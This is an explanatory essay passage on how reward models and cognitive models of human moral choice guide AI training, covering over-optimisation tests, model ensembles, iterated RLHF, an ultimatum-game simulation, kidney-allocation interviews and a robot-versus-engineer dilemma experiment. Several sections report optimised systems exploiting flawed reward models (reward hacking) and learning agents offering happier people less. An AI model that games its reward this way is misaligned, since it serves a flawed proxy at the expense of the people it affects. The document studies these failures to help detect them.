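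They also proved that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be extremely slow. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to produce, the scores provide almost no signal for improving it. They built such a reward model by shrinking the gaps between scores without changing their order, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. Accuracy still matters, because with longer training the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

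Some errors matter much more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified kind of training, errors about answers the system rarely produces have almost no effect. The apology from the earlier example might therefore do little damage in a short training run, though it would ruin a choice from 10,000 answers. But the longer the training, the rarer such answers have to be for this guarantee to hold. Shang and colleagues also report that accuracy measures that count harmful errors more heavily usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

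Benchmarks are particularly poor at predicting how well reward models meant to reflect individual users will perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best benchmark's ranking of these models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking at picking answers and 0.37 with their ranking after training. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. This is discouraging for moral choice, where people differ so much that Keswani and colleagues recommend a separate model for each person.

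### Testing a model under optimisation

Developers can look for these failures before they train anything. The test goes roughly as follows:

1. Have an optimiser select the highest-scoring of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 options. For a model with few features, search every possible combination of them.
2. Mix the selected options with randomly drawn ones and ask new people to compare them, without showing the scores.
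3. For each strength of optimisation, compare how often people prefer the selected option with how often the model predicts they will.
4. Look for features that the selected options share, and check the results for different groups separately.

Suppose the model predicts that people will prefer a selected option to a random one 95% of the time, but they do so in only 70 of 100 comparisons. The predicted difference in scores is 2.9 log-odds and the observed difference is 0.8, so the model overrates the selected option by about 2.1 log-odds. People still prefer the selected option, so this much optimisation has helped. If they prefer it in only 55% of comparisons when the optimiser has ten times as many options, the developer has gone past the turning point.

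The judges must be able to recognise a bad option. People without legal training might well have preferred the longer, more confident answers in *Better Call Reward*. For moral dilemmas, it may help to give the judges more time and information than the original participants had.

Comparing several models that fit equally well takes less work, because it needs no new judgments. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that reward models with similar performance on their training data can score the same output very differently once optimisation has moved a system away from those data. For a kidney program, the side-by-side comparison described earlier should therefore include the patients that each model ranks highest.

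Averaging the models' scores also reduces overrating, provided their errors differ. In the example with 100 equally good options, averaging four models with independent errors cuts the overrating from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.25. If half the variance of the errors is common to all the models, averaging four only cuts it to about 2.0, and adding more models can't bring it below about 1.8. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that reward models built from the same base model may share flawed preferences. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that an option is good.

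If the test finds a flaw, the obvious remedy is to add the new judgments to the data and refit the model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times with small language models and simulated judges. Over-optimisation decreased, especially when they kept the data from every round, but the gains shrank after the third round and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Each refitted model also needs a test with new options, since the old ones are now in its training data.

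### Training against a simulated person

A cognitive model can also stand in for a person while an AI system learns how to treat people. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) tried this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of a sum of money. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People usually offer about half and often reject offers below 30%.

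The simulated responder used a small number of imagined outcomes to compare each offer with what it expected, and accepted if the offer seemed better. Ten learning agents then played against it for 10,000 rounds each. An agent could offer any multiple of 10% and tried to maximise the value of what it kept. The agents began with no information about which offers the responder would accept, and they settled on offering 50%.

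The researchers also simulated moods by changing how strongly the responder disliked losses. Over 100,000 rounds, agents learned to offer 60% to a responder in a bad mood and 40% to one in a good mood. The direction of this difference fits earlier experiments, in which people rejected more low offers when in a bad mood and fewer when in a good one.

The study shows that a learning agent can find profitable offers by playing against a cognitive model, without thousands of rounds with paid participants. But the agents never played against people, so the study doesn't show that these offers would earn the most from people. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, offering 60% is better than offering 50% only when the responder rejects an even split at least 20% of the time. Nobandegani and colleagues cite evidence that bad moods make people reject low offers, but an even split is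 not a low offer. Experimenters could test whether people in a bad mood reject even splits that often.

The agents also probably did not learn about fairness. They offered half because lower offers risked rejection, so they would presumably offer nothing to someone who could not refuse. Even if the simulation were perfect, they would have learned to offer people less when those people are happy. Responders accept these lower offers, but they might object to a machine that deliberately offered them less when they were happy.

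### Would people want a machine to choose as they do?

A test under optimisation can't detect a prejudice that the judges share, because it treats their judgments as correct. A model could pass it, along with all the tests in earlier sections, and still reproduce the effects of people's tiredness, favouritism and dislike of certain groups. Finding out whether people would endorse these patterns requires asking them for more than their choices.

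The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues give some idea of what people say when asked. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which features should count, chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their reasons. To make the decisions manageable, many ignored small differences between patients or based their choice on a single feature. In one pair, one participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while another decided that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer.

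As they talked, four participants changed their minds about which features mattered. One said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should be irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some decisions, and a few of them said more information about the patients might change their answers. A survey would have recorded a definite choice in each case.

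Participants also disagreed about whether an AI system should copy them. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with considerable human oversight. Some felt that being parents biased them towards patients with dependents, and hoped a machine would be more objective. Another participant worried that AI systems "don't think like me" and might rank priorities differently. An accurate model of each person's choices would address that worry, but it would also reproduce the bias the parents hoped a machine would avoid.

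The participants were 20 Americans who knew from the start that the study was about AI, so the counts are weak evidence about the wider public. The interviews also showed why it is hard to ask people what they endorse. When the researchers asked how participants made their decisions, many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

### Different standards for people, machines and designers

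Most moral surveys ask what a person should do in a dilemma. A developer who trains a system on the answers assumes people would want a machine to do the same and would approve of someone building it that way. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested these assumptions in a preregistered experiment with 1,002 American adults. In their scenario, a runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Each participant judged one of four agents, saying whether diverting the train was permissible and whether the agent should do it.

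| Agent that participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The answers for the repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was that 13.4 percentage points fewer people said the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than said the robot should divert it (p = 0.001). Merely mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot reduced support for diverting the train by 10.4 points (p = 0.008).

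Support for the engineers was 7.8 points lower than for the repairman, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.058). The study is good evidence that people judge a robot differently when they think about its designers, but only weak evidence that they hold designers to a stricter standard than a person at the scene. It also used only one dilemma and only American participants.

Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the stricter judgments. Programming a robot turns one tragic decision into a standing policy, and some people may object to any machine making such decisions. Their analysis of participants' written explanations offers some support for the second. The objection that robots lack moral agency appeared in 12.4% of explanations about the programmed robot and 7.6% of those about the plain robot. However, this analysis was exploratory, and a language model coded the explanations.

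A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a system that only follows the majority would act the same way in all of them. But the size of the majority varied, which matters for a system that weighs scores. A Bradley-Terry model would put diverting the train 1.31 log-odds ahead if trained on the answers about the robot, and 0.63 ahead if trained on those about the engineers. In a more evenly balanced dilemma, a shift of this size could reverse the majority.

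Other dilemmas may produce differences of another kind. Chen and Xie cite earlier research in which people were more likely to say that fairness should come before total benefit when an AI system, rather than a person, was allocating scarce resources. Because kidneys are scarce, this suggests that a survey about what a doctor should do is a poor guide to what people want from a program that allocates them.

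### Which judgments should a system learn from?

The simplest policy is to train on the choices people actually make. Developers then don't have to decide which of the public's judgments are mistakes, anyone can check the model against new choices, and the people the system affects influence it directly. The main objection is that the system will copy patterns that people reject. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine favoured high-status characters in their choices, but not when they used sliders to state their preferences. A car trained on those choices would spare an executive rather than a homeless person, even if the visitors would defend their slider answers instead.

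Another policy is to correct the judgments before training on them. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) discusses training AI on what the public would believe if free of ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias. For kidney allocation, this could mean telling participants how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, leaving out features that people consider irrelevant, such as race, and adjusting the model based on experiments on how unbiased participants choose.

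They also propose a broader method called computational reflective equilibrium. In philosophy, reflective equilibrium means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as formulas or code, measure the judgments in representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on a growing set of test cases. Suppose a kidney program gives priority to patients in better general health. Simulations might show that this rule disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney disease. The researchers would then revise the principle, or reconsider the judgments behind it, and test again.

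The main objection to correcting judgments is that somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. Few people would object to explaining dialysis, but one of the kidney interviewees feared an AI system that had lost its empathy, and might not want developers to remove what they considered excessive emotion. Reflective equilibrium leaves a similar choice open. When the German commission rejected age as a criterion and the public favoured the young, researchers could have restored agreement by changing either the principle or the judgments. Awad and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest drawing on democratic methods for settling disagreements, but leave the details to other work. Researchers also have no real choices to check the corrected model against, unless they can create the ideal conditions and ask people again.

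The most cautious policy is to use the model only as evidence. A hospital committee could study which features the public cares about and then write the allocation rules itself. Awad and colleagues describe a similar use in intensive care, where an algorithm could reveal factors that influence doctors' decisions without the doctors realizing it. Ethicists and doctors, with input from the public, would then decide whether those factors were sound reasons or biases. Most of the kidney interviewees also recommended leaving the final decision to people.

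The main objection is that this gives an AI system nothing to learn from. A chatbot meets far more situations than any committee can discuss, so its developers need some training signal. Without a tested model of moral choice, they may use one that nobody has examined. Keeping a person in charge may also achieve less than expected. Awad and colleagues mention a judge who relies on a machine's advice about bail so that the machine will take the blame if the decision proves controversial. One kidney interviewee looked forward to following the computer's recommendation and not feeling guilty.

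How far this objection applies depends on the system. Kidney allocation uses a few features and a rule short enough for a committee to read, so the committee can treat the model as evidence and still write a rule that a program can follow. For a system that needs a score in every situation, developers could at least check the main patterns in the fitted model before training on it. They could describe a pattern, such as giving a heavy drinker lower priority, and ask people whether engineers should build it into the system. Given Chen and Xie's results, people may answer that question differently from the question of which patient a doctor should choose.
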